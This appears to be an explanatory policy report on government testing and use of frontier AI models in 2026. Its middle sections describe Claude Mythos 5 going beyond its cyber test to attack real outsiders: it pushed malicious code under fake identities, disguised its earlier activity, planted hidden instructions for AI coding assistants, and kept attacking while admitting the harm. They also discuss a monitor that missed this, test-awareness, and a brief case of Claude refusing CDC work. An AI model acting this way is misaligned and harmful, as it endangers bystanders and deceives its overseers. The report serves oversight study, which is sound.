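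| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs solved | None | All 11 that finished | All 12 |
| Median time to solve | n/a | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | n/a | $429 | $168 |

One of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in model usage. The model succeeded in all twelve of its runs, which is fairly strong evidence that it is reliable. If the runs were independent and the true success rate on this network were 78 percent, the chance of twelve straight successes would be about 5 percent (0.78^12), so the true rate is probably higher.

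Besides running known hacking tools, the models formed and tested hypotheses about the network and built or repaired tools of their own. UK AISI had not seen this in its ranges before. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

The conditions favored the models in several ways. According to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so the results don't show what a public user could do. Nobody was defending the network, whereas a real company's security staff might notice an intruder during a 15-hour attack. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than UK AISI intended. The range was still hard enough that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

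OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability, the highest level in its safety framework. Under the framework's 2025 version, a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy mainly tests the second ability, and only on a single network. UK AISI said its results supported OpenAI's rating, which is a reasonable reading, but the results alone wouldn't establish it.

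It is hard to tell whether the test influenced OpenAI. UK AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13. OpenAI launched the model with the "Critical" rating about a week later, so it could have seen early results before settling on it. UK AISI presented its findings as agreeing with OpenAI's judgment and reported no change to the release. The visible response came from the National Cyber Security Centre, which told organizations to reassess their defenses immediately.

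A private evaluator had already seen much of the jump in ability. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol. On a set of challenges using real software and hardware, the success rate on easy tasks rose from 14 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 percent for GPT-6 Astra. It rose from 15 to 30 percent on medium tasks and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. Neither model solved a task at the top level, "Elite". On a separate test of complete attacks, the average success rate rose from 27 to 59 percent.

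Irregular's results showed that GPT-6 Astra was a much better hacker than its predecessor. Zero Energy added evidence that the model could reliably take over a whole network that had no known way in. That could matter a great deal to an official advising hospitals or power companies. But a private company helped create the range, and nothing in its design seems to require secret information, so a well-funded private evaluator could probably have built something similar. The government contributed the security centre's review and a direct connection to the officials who issue warnings.

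Testing models with safeguards off also gives governments some warning about future open models, which nobody will be able to restrict. In a separate comparison, UK AISI found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap held, an open model could match GPT-6.2 Astra between about March and June 2027, and its users could remove any safeguards. The gap might widen or narrow before then. Governments could not make this forecast by testing only the public product, with its safeguards on.

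The Zero Energy range can't measure the next advance, because once a model solves a range every time, a better model can only solve it faster or more cheaply. UK AISI will need a harder test. This one took five months of work, and the first Astra models tested on it solved it.

### Claude Mythos 5 and a real software project

In July 2026, UK AISI's own testing put outsiders at risk. The institute ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare an old cyber range with a new one. Each model had to find a protected piece of data inside a simulated network. The testers had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and left the models connected to the internet, as was normal for the institute's cyber tests, so that the models could download tools as a human attacker would.

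On the morning of July 28, the institute's security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff reviewed the run and found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was trying to slip malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share software. They stopped the tests and isolated the machines within an hour. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later, described 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 carried out 17 of them in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the other two in one of its 35 runs.

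In the worst run, Mythos 5 researched the project's maintainers, submitted its code for approval and created several fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly questioned the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent people files containing malicious code and planted hidden instructions for their AI coding assistants. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found the messages and reused its accounts.

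The maintainer refused the code, and a suspicious member of the public opened it only in an isolated environment. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but admitted that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that this had depended on people's vigilance. The testers had provided the internet connection themselves, so this was not an escape from a sealed test environment.

The institute's design choices contributed in other ways. Errors in some prompts led the model to treat the challenge as unsolvable by permitted means. The institute also hadn't told it to leave outsiders alone, assuming that models with alignment training (training to act as their developers intend) didn't need that instruction. But these mistakes don't fully explain the behavior, because Mythos 5 sometimes acted this way even when it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

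UK AISI also said that the tested configurations were not commercially available. However, iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that Anthropic offers Mythos 5 to invited organizations for defensive security work, without the safety classifiers built into Claude Fable 5, its publicly available counterpart. Those organizations may have other controls, but their version seems closer to the tested one than an ordinary chatbot is.

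### What the October investigations found

Mythos 5 had described the people it attacked as "personas", meaning characters invented for the exercise. If it had good reason to think so, a confusing test would mostly explain the incident. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tried to find out whether it did by replaying the incident in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a UK AISI study published on October 23. An AI system invented the internet's replies, so no action reached a real person.

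An agent on a long task periodically summarizes its work and continues from that summary. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and inserted up to 16 facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. For each edited summary, they asked the model directly about the attack and also let it continue the task.

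After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would hurt a real person and was outside the task. But even with all 16 edits, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A tester who had only interviewed the model would have misjudged how it would act.

Järviniemi and colleagues think the model engaged in "motivated reasoning", accepting bad arguments because they allowed it to finish the task. For example, Mythos 5 noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and concluded that the maintainer was part of the test, though many human programmers have such files. The study identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and all of them favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the model had merely been confused, some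 of its mistakes should have favored the conclusion that the maintainer was real.

The institute also built 100 simulated hacking challenges to see whether other models would attack outsiders. This table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task, and the main reason it gave in its reasoning when it didn't:

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
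|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60 percent | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32 percent | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 percent | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 percent | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 percent | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3 percent | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | Outside the task, or harmful |
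| GPT-5.5 | 0 | Practical obstacles |

The last column affects how to interpret some low scores. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, mainly because it predicted that the attack would fail, so a more capable model that reasoned the same way might attempt it. Opus 4.8 often ran out of working memory before its runs ended, and its rate could also have been higher with more time.

Newer Claude models behaved much better than Mythos 5, but they also more often raised the possibility that their behavior was being tested, which Mythos 5 did in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore couldn't tell whether Anthropic had made its models safer or the models had become better at spotting a test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), UK AISI and Anthropic disagree on this point. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of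 its runs that the replies it was getting were fabricated, so it may have treated its attacks as harmless, though they still broke the rules of its task.

Anthropic published its own investigation, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day. It confirmed that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, with the internet deliberately connected and the safeguards off. Anthropic faulted the model as well as the test, describing the model's conduct as severe overreach and dishonesty, according to Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026).

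Special access made the British study possible. The researchers could read each model's full reasoning and said they couldn't have understood the incident without it. They could also run every model without its cyber classifiers. But they lacked information about how Anthropic had trained Mythos 5. They suspect that the training rewarded finishing tasks so strongly that it favored convenient false beliefs, but testing this properly would require the training records.

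### Whether Anthropic or a private evaluator would have found it

Similar behavior had already occurred in private testing. On July 30, two days after UK AISI discovered its incident, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organizations' systems during cyber evaluations. The private evaluator had told the models that they had no internet access, but an error had left them connected. Forkast identified the evaluator as Irregular and reported that Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded.

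Anthropic found those three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts of past tests. According to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed some transcripts, and the company found a fourth case, from January, in August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. A private evaluator's tests had therefore produced the same kind of behavior months before UK AISI saw it. Anthropic took about seven months to identify the first case, while UK AISI caught its own within about three days of the first unsanctioned action.

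UK AISI had no system for monitoring the tests as they ran. Its alarm came from general network security, which any evaluator could install, so the difference doesn't show that governments are better testers. The alarm went off because Mythos 5's use of Tor was unusual. If the model had used an ordinary connection, UK AISI might also have taken much longer to notice.

Anthropic concluded that one of its automatic monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behavior in one of the earlier incidents, because the model's reasoning made its actions sound legitimate. A developer that relied on such a monitor could overlook the same problem many times. This is a good reason for outside testers to read transcripts themselves, although private testers with full access could do that too. Järviniemi and colleagues ran their 100 scenarios on a version of Petri, Anthropic's publicly released testing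 tool, so another team could repeat most of the experiment if developers gave it the same access.

Government involvement probably made more difference to what the public learned. UK AISI named the models, described the most serious actions and admitted its own errors within a week. It also tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in the same scenarios. Either company could have studied its own model, but it would have needed the other company's permission to read the other model's full reasoning. A private evaluator that both companies trusted could have made the same comparison.

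### The risks of testing and what changed

UK AISI needed realistic conditions to learn what the models could do, and those conditions exposed strangers to an attack. Evaluators had commonly connected models to the internet and removed their cyber safeguards. The institute acknowledged that it had accepted this risk with weaker models and hadn't reconsidered it quickly enough. There had been warnings. In April, UK AISI had found that an AI agent in one of its test environments could infer which organization was running it and the identity of a human operator. OpenAI disclosed a security incident on July 21, and Anthropic paused all its own cyber evaluations on July 23, two days before the first unsanctioned action in UK AISI's tests. UK AISI's summary of its own incident mentions no warning from Anthropic.

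Sealed simulations may not be enough on their own, although the October study used them to find the same behavior without endangering anyone. The researchers built their scenarios after learning from the real incident what to look for, and GPT-6 Astra's suspicions show that simulations may become less informative as models improve. A sensible compromise is to connect a model only to the outside services that a test requires and to watch each run as it happens. UK AISI has moved in this direction. It now requires staff to justify internet access, and it said it would add real-time monitoring and check that models can solve each task by permitted means. It also searched about 40,000 transcripts of its earlier tests for similar behavior and arranged for METR to review the incident independently.

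The political response was quick but has not produced a law. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman who sponsors the bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act, said on August 6 that the findings made it more urgent to pass the bill before the end of the year.

In August, Anthropic said it looked forward to working with UK AISI to understand the July incident (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). In September, however, it released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) described this as the first time the company had bypassed the British testers. The timing alone doesn't show that the July incident was the reason. The two organizations continued to share transcripts and findings, and UK AISI had tested Mythos 5.1 by late October, when customers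 already had access to it.

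## How evaluation access differs from operational deployment

UK AISI and the NSA both ran Anthropic's Mythos models in 2026. Both wanted to learn what the models could do, but the NSA also had military networks to defend and foreign ones to study. Officials and companies call both arrangements "access", although the NSA's was at least partly operational deployment, in which an agency uses a model for its own work. A company that welcomes testers may still refuse some operational users, and an agency that obtains a model for testing may later use it operationally.

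### Seven tests

| Test | Typical evaluation | Typical deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Learn what the model can do and how it fails | Get the agency's work done |
| Version of the model | Unreleased, or with reduced safeguards | Released, or adapted for the agency |
| Setting | A separate test system | The agency's working systems |
| Duration | A fixed period | Open-ended |
| Contract terms | Testers may attempt forbidden tasks | A usage policy allows some tasks and forbids others |
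| Who sees the outputs | Testers, who report to the developer | The agency's staff |
| What the agency can do afterward | Judge the model better | Do new work, or the same work faster |

Setting and duration are the least reliable of these ways to tell evaluation from deployment. NNSA's staff red-teamed Claude in a secure environment for about a year, while an agency could use a chatbot for real work on ordinary office computers for only a month.

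The version of the model doesn't reliably distinguish evaluation from deployment, because agencies also put to work models that the public can't get, whether unreleased or with reduced safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 partners in April 2026 without releasing it to the public, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a federal judge noted news reports from around that time that the NSA and NASA were starting to deploy it. The order, which ruled on a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, also gives an unusually detailed account of how the military uses a frontier model.

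Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic built for national security customers. The commercial Claude has safeguards that can intervene when they detect harmful activity, while Claude Gov has a limited monitor that scores prompts for risk but can't intervene. Evaluators want fewer safeguards because refusals hide a model's capabilities, and agencies that use models in their work want fewer because refusals block legitimate tasks. In 2025, for example, the commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. An agency that has a model with reduced safeguards could therefore be using it for either evaluation or operational work.

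Contract terms separate evaluation from deployment better. By January 2026, the usage policy for the Pentagon's work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Such a list is of little use to testers, who must ask the model to do forbidden things to find out whether it will. But some contracts cover both activities. Under a Pentagon agreement of July 2025, worth up to $200 million, Anthropic was to build working prototypes trained on defense data and help defense experts anticipate how adversaries might misuse AI.

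Evaluation and operational use also differ in who sees the outputs. Evaluators produce findings about the model and normally give them to the developer. Staff who use a model in their work produce intelligence summaries, software or research, which the agency keeps, and Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts. The difference is less clear when evaluations are secret, because NNSA also kept most of its findings from Anthropic.

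Evaluation access and operational deployment differ in purpose, but outsiders can't observe an agency's purpose, and an agency can have both purposes at once or switch from one to the other. The effect of losing access is easier to check. If the developer cut off access, evaluators could stop the same day and would only stop learning about the model, while an agency that relied on it would have work it could no longer do. President Trump's February 2026 ban on Anthropic's products gave such agencies six months to phase them out. The military had built Claude deeply into the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sensors into one picture for troops, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

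### Claude in a Top Secret cloud, and its contract exceptions

NNSA's 2024 tests of Claude were an evaluation, although they took place in a Top Secret environment. The partnership produced a safeguard for Claude's users. NNSA learned more about Claude but did not gain a new tool for its weapons work.

Anthropic supplied Claude 3 Sonnet to intelligence agencies for operational use as well as to NNSA for testing. In 2024, Anthropic announced that the model, which NNSA had been red-teaming since April, was available in the marketplace that Amazon Web Services runs for the US intelligence community. The NNSA test also ran on Amazon's cloud, so the names of the model and the cloud supplier weren't enough to distinguish the test from the deployment.

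Anthropic's general usage policy would have ruled out much intelligence work, so the company wrote contractual exceptions for selected agencies. These agencies could use Claude for legally authorized analysis of foreign intelligence, such as identifying covert influence campaigns or giving early warning of military activity. Anthropic kept its bans on disinformation, weapons design, censorship and malicious cyber operations.

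In the same post, Anthropic said it had recently let UK AISI test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and that UK AISI had shared its results with the American institute. This testing and the exceptions were separate arrangements, with different models, governments and terms. But test results could affect whether a model qualified for the exceptions, which applied only at AI Safety Level 2, a relatively low rating on Anthropic's own scale of catastrophic risk. A model that did alarmingly well on tests of dangerous abilities could therefore have been excluded.

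The exceptions also show how a deployment can expand. In 2024 Anthropic still listed malicious cyber operations among the uses it prohibited for intelligence agencies. By January 2026 its policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations. Testers can also expand an evaluation to new topics, but this gives them more findings rather than the new powers an agency gains when more uses are permitted.

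### Livermore and Los Alamos

Two of the three nuclear weapons laboratories that NNSA oversees have adopted frontier models for their own research. In July 2025, Lawrence Livermore decided to make Claude available to more than 10,000 scientists, researchers and other staff for work on subjects including nuclear deterrence, energy security and materials science. This is deployment because the access had no announced end date, the staff wanted research results, and losing Claude would slow their work.

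Anthropic announced its nuclear classifier with NNSA only a month later. When it joined the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, Anthropic listed both the classifier and the Livermore rollout as past projects with the department. It also expected to use what it learned from the department's scientists to develop its tools. The department was thus a tester, a customer and a source of product feedback. The tests still apply to each project separately. A Livermore chemist who uses Claude to plan an experiment isn't evaluating the model's risks, even if a colleague at the lab is.

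Los Alamos is harder to classify. On August 28, 2025, its Venado supercomputer was running OpenAI's o-series reasoning models on a classified network, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* (2025). Researchers from all three weapons laboratories share the machine. NNSA said they would use it to study how plutonium ages, among other things. That is ordinary weapons-laboratory work, so it counts as deployment. NNSA also listed "ensuring effective guardrails against biological threats", but didn't specify whether this meant testing if AI models help people make biological weapons, which would be evaluation, or designing defenses against an outbreak, which would be deployment.

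Before Los Alamos ran OpenAI's models on Venado, it had worked with OpenAI on AI safety and on assessing the models' reasoning abilities. By then, staff across the national laboratories were regularly using OpenAI models for hundreds of applications. Because Venado is used for both evaluation and operational work, each project on it has to be categorized separately as one or the other.

*A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, points out that sharing a machine lets developers and laboratories train and test models on computers built for national security work. But it also warns that hackers seeking a company's trade secrets might reach information related to nuclear weapons, or that officials might mistake commercial spying for reconnaissance of nuclear systems and overreact. A short evaluation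 carries some of the same risk while the model is on site, but an open-ended deployment carries it for years and usually connects the model to more of the laboratory's data.

### The NSA as tester and user

The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an intelligence conference in August 2026, "We want access to all the models." Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* noted that this could mean using a model through a company's service, running a copy inside a government system or receiving it for security testing. Kosiba didn't say which he meant, or whether any developer had supplied an unreleased model. But he added that the agency would "take advantage of that", which sounds more like operational use than evaluation.

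In June, the White House gave the NSA roles in both evaluating and deploying frontier models. Under Executive Order 14409, the agency's director selects "covered frontier models", which the government can examine under a voluntary scheme for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. A separate directive required intelligence and defense agencies to give their staff the most advanced models without delay. According to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*, the head of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate described plans in September to have AI sort through the huge volume of data the agency collects, a use that counts as deployment on all seven tests.

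The agency's work with Mythos is much harder to classify as evaluation or deployment. Defense One relayed a New York Times report that the NSA was using versions of the model "on an experimental basis" to test the defenses of US military networks. It was also evaluating how well Mythos could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. UK AISI also measures models' hacking ability, but it does so on cyber ranges, and a way into a simulated network has no use once the test ends. A test on a real Chinese network would also produce intelligence, because the same run that showed the NSA what Mythos can do would show it how to break into a rival's computers.

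Even the best of the seven tests fails here, because a weakness found in a real foreign network is both an evaluation result and a new capability. The NSA could restore the distinction between evaluation and operational use by testing on simulated targets, or by deleting any real weaknesses it found abroad and barring its hackers from seeing them. A spy agency has strong reasons not to do that, and some would say it would be failing at its job if it did. Real networks also make for a better test, since simulated ones leave out much of what makes an attack hard.

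The 30-day window also raises questions about how the government would use the models. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* mentions the window while discussing how governments might misuse powerful AI, because parts of the US government would have frontier models before almost anyone else. Supporters of the order can reply that it sets up an evaluation scheme, but this reply would be stronger if the government stated publicly that testers may not pass the models, or anything found with them, to colleagues who carry out operations.

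The NSA's reliance on Mythos also exposed it to decisions by the Commerce Department and Anthropic. On June 12, 2026, the department barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic responded by switching both models off for every customer. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 until the department lifted the restrictions on June 30.

### What the Pentagon dispute shows about separating them

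In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon wanted to offer Claude on GenAI.mil, its platform for AI tools, and told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those as well. Otherwise he would label it a supply-chain risk (a supplier that might sabotage or subvert military systems) or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits.

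Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump announced his ban and Hegseth announced the label. Within hours, OpenAI said it had agreed to deploy its models on the military's classified networks, Scientific American reported.

The best argument for the Pentagon is about reliability. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of an essential product. A commander who plans around a model does need to know that it will be available and how it may be used. But Anthropic's limits were only contractual, and it couldn't enforce them technically or see whether the Pentagon was following them. The reliability argument applies only to deployment, because no military operation depends on an evaluation.

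Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk rested on two laws, and the courts have split. On August 27 the California court set aside the designation under the first law, finding that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026), so the Pentagon can keep removing Anthropic's products from its systems. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse thought a rehearing likely because the same court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit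 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

CAISI kept its agreement with Anthropic, Axios reported in May. Reuters' *Federal agencies skirt Trump's Anthropic ban to test its advanced AI model* (2026) cited a Politico story, which Reuters could not confirm, that CAISI was testing how well Mythos could hack in mid-April. Other offices in the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, had removed Anthropic's products from their systems in early March. The department seems to have stopped using Claude but continued to test it.

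This is weaker evidence than it seems because the California court had blocked the president's ban on March 26, almost three weeks before the Politico story. The government's central purchasing agency then restored Claude to its platform for other agencies. By April, civilian agencies were free to use Anthropic's models as well as test them. It isn't clear whether CAISI kept testing during the four weeks the ban was in force.

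However, the dispute may have interrupted the nuclear-risk testing itself. In those weeks, NNSA told its teams to "pause work" it funded wherever they were using Anthropic's AI, and it sent Anthropic stop-work orders. On its face, that instruction covered tests as well as research. Claude was available across Livermore at the time, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026).

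Better evidence comes from comparing the companies that had each kind of agreement in early May 2026. CAISI had announced testing agreements with five developers. Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) listed the companies with separate Pentagon deals for use on classified systems:

| Company | Announced CAISI testing agreement | Pentagon deal for classified use |
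|---|---|---|
| Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| xAI, listed under SpaceX in the Pentagon deals | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | No |
| Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Reflection | No | Yes |

Each kind of agreement can evidently exist without the other, though most of the leading developers had both. The last row is weaker evidence than it seems, because Amazon mainly supplies cloud services and the Pentagon does its own checks. Before the Pentagon approves a new Claude model for operations, for instance, it and its cloud suppliers test the model's security and compare its answers to realistic prompts with human answers.

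The Pentagon's break with Anthropic wasn't complete. The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, obtained exceptions that let it keep working with Mythos. Emil Michael, Hegseth's deputy for technology, emailed Anthropic on March 4, a day after the formal designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

The dispute shows that separate agreements with separate agencies help protect evaluation access. The two limits that Anthropic refused to drop had nothing to do with CAISI's tests, so the dispute gave neither side a reason to stop testing. The testing exceptions in the June 2026 national security memorandum rest on the same distinction between evaluation and operational use. But a president who orders agencies to stop using a company's technology can halt both kinds of access at once, and a company that feels mistreated as a supplier can withdraw from voluntary testing.

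### What agencies learn about risk by using a model

Long use can reveal failures that a short test would probably miss. Suppose a model makes a serious error once in every 10,000 tasks. Evaluators who run 300 tasks have about a 3 percent chance of seeing it (1 − 0.9999^300). If Livermore's 10,000 staff each gave the model five tasks a day, they would see it about five times a day. They would also use the model in ways no tester had planned, with their own data and software and under deadline pressure.

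People can learn from those errors only if someone notices and reports them. If staff spotted one in ten and reported one in ten of those, Livermore would get about one report every 20 working days. The numbers are hypothetical, but they illustrate why a reporting system matters as much as the amount of use. Kosiba said that NSA staff would always "double-, triple-check" what the models produce to make sure the agency was obeying the law. If they also recorded each mistake they caught, the agency would build a record of failures in real work that no outside evaluator could match.

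In one documented case, the CDC found through use that Claude was refusing requests. Once Anthropic heard about the refusals, it worked with the government and its partners to fix them. But the refusals had reduced Claude's usefulness without making it more dangerous, and everyday work seldom reveals dangerous abilities.

Developers also see little of how governments use their models. Forethought notes that government contracts often require zero data retention, so the company keeps no record of prompts or answers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic can't even see the risk scores that Claude Gov's monitor records. Anthropic said that, apart from the argument over usage limits, it had received only positive feedback about Claude's performance from its government customers. That could mean that Claude did well, or that users didn't pass on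 their complaints.

CAISI might learn from the scores what kinds of risky request arise in military work and how the model responds. But the Pentagon would have to share them, and many would reveal something about secret operations. Forethought recommends that legislatures require agencies to log their use of AI, treat the logs as official records and have software flag suspicious AI behavior to oversight bodies. It also wants the Government Accountability Office to be better able to audit national security uses. These proposals are meant mainly to stop officials from abusing AI, but evaluators could also learn from the logs if cleared staff removed the operational details.

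According to the use argument, officials come to understand AI by working with it. But the Pentagon had used Claude for almost two years when Michael wrote the risk assessment behind the supply-chain label in March 2026, and he still warned of two impossible risks: that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during a military operation, and that the model could degrade as the company fed it new data. A deployed Claude model doesn't change, and Anthropic can't access it. An update means replacing it with a new model, which the Pentagon would test first. The government later dropped the claim that Anthropic could interfere in real time and argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version.

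This appears to weaken the use argument, but the court also concluded that the stated reasons were probably a pretext, so Michael's memo may be weak evidence of what the Pentagon's engineers knew. It does show that an agency with long experience of a model can still include basic errors about it in an official risk assessment.

The years of use also didn't settle how far anyone could trust Claude. At the appeals court's hearing in May 2026, Judge Gregory Katsas called the model "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box AI model. Anthropic based its view that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons on its own training and testing of the model.

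### Whether a case for testing is also a case for use

Evaluation and deployment are arguably the ends of one continuum. The same versions of a model run on the same clouds for both purposes. The Pentagon tests models before it uses them, the NSA's tests can produce usable intelligence, and Venado hosts both kinds of project. Agencies run pilots partly to get work done and partly to decide whether to continue. On this view, it makes little sense for a law to permit "testing" and restrict "use", and legislators should instead regulate specific features, such as whether an agency may keep a model's output, connect the model to live systems or go on using it indefinitely.

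The arrangements are well described as a continuum, but a reason for one end isn't necessarily a reason for the other. When Axios revealed NNSA's tests in 2024, Marina Favaro, who led Anthropic's national security policy, justified them by citing the government's unique expertise in judging certain security risks. That supports giving Claude to NNSA's red-teamers, but not providing it to 10,000 people at Livermore.

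Deployment needs its own justification. An agency has to show that the model does the work well enough, that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks of depending on a supplier, and that somebody can check how officials use it. Forethought's greatest concern is that leaders could use AI to carry out unlawful orders that soldiers or civil servants would have refused or delayed. It says a perfectly obedient model would make this worse. These dangers hardly arise when a small team tests a model on a simulated network. People who worry about state surveillance can therefore consistently support government testing, and the case for testing doesn't justify giving officials AI for intelligence work.

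An agency that plans to use a model has good reason to test it first, as the Pentagon does. The case for testing can itself justify one kind of use, a trial to find failures that appear only in real work. Such a trial would need a fixed end date, a log of errors and a requirement to send the findings to CAISI or a similar body. To keep the model after the trial, the agency would have to argue that it was worth having for the work itself.

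## What lets a government demand access and act on the results

When UK AISI discovered in July 2026 that Mythos 5 had attacked strangers, it could stop its own tests but could not order Anthropic to restrict the model. A test result changes what happens next only if the developer accepts it or someone in government has the power to act. Governments get access to frontier models in three main ways:

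| Basis for access | Who may refuse | What officials may do with a bad result | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | The developer | Tell the developer and warn others | Any model whose developer declines |
| Executive pressure (United States, 2026) | The developer, at some risk | Ask for a delay or limited release, or turn to other laws | Open-weight models, and dangers unrelated to hacking |
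| Legislation (EU AI Act) | Nobody the act covers, without risking a fine | Demand fixes, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market | Models that companies don't offer in the EU, and military uses |

### What a developer risks under a voluntary agreement

A developer that declines voluntary testing breaks no law. It gives up free advice from experts, some of whom know things its own staff can't know, and it may look as if it has something to hide. Anthropic accepted those drawbacks when it released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to UK AISI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI didn't cover other frontier companies and didn't require anyone to publish results.

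A developer can also cooperate fully, hear from testers that its model is dangerous, and release it anyway. The testers could then warn other agencies or the public, if their confidentiality terms allow it. If people harmed by the model learned of a written warning, they could also use it in court to show that the company knew of the danger.

These risks may be enough when a repair is cheap, as it was for the flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. They are a weaker incentive when the right response is a long delay. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 billion in damage, for an expected loss of $100 million. If a delay would remove the danger and cost the developer $40 million, it is worth it for society as a whole. But if the developer expects to pay only a tenth of any damage, its own expected loss is $10 million, so it does better by releasing the model. Accurate testing makes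 both sides aware of this conflict of interest but doesn't remove it.

### Executive Order 14409 step by step

The US government's main attempt to get earlier access to models followed Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Anthropic said that the model had found thousands of software vulnerabilities. Some officials compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI", Tech Policy Press reported, and an early draft of the order asked for up to 90 days' access before release. Trump signed a milder version on June 2. The text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out this process:

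1. **Benchmark.** Within 60 days, the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified way to measure models' cyber capabilities and set a threshold.
2. **Designation.** Developers may ask whether a model they are building passes the threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting CISA and White House advisers. A model that passes is a "covered frontier model".
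3. **Access.** Developers may give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. The government must protect the company's secrets and accept limits on how it uses the model.
4. **Trusted partners.** The government and the developer together choose who else gets the model early, with the aim of strengthening the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.
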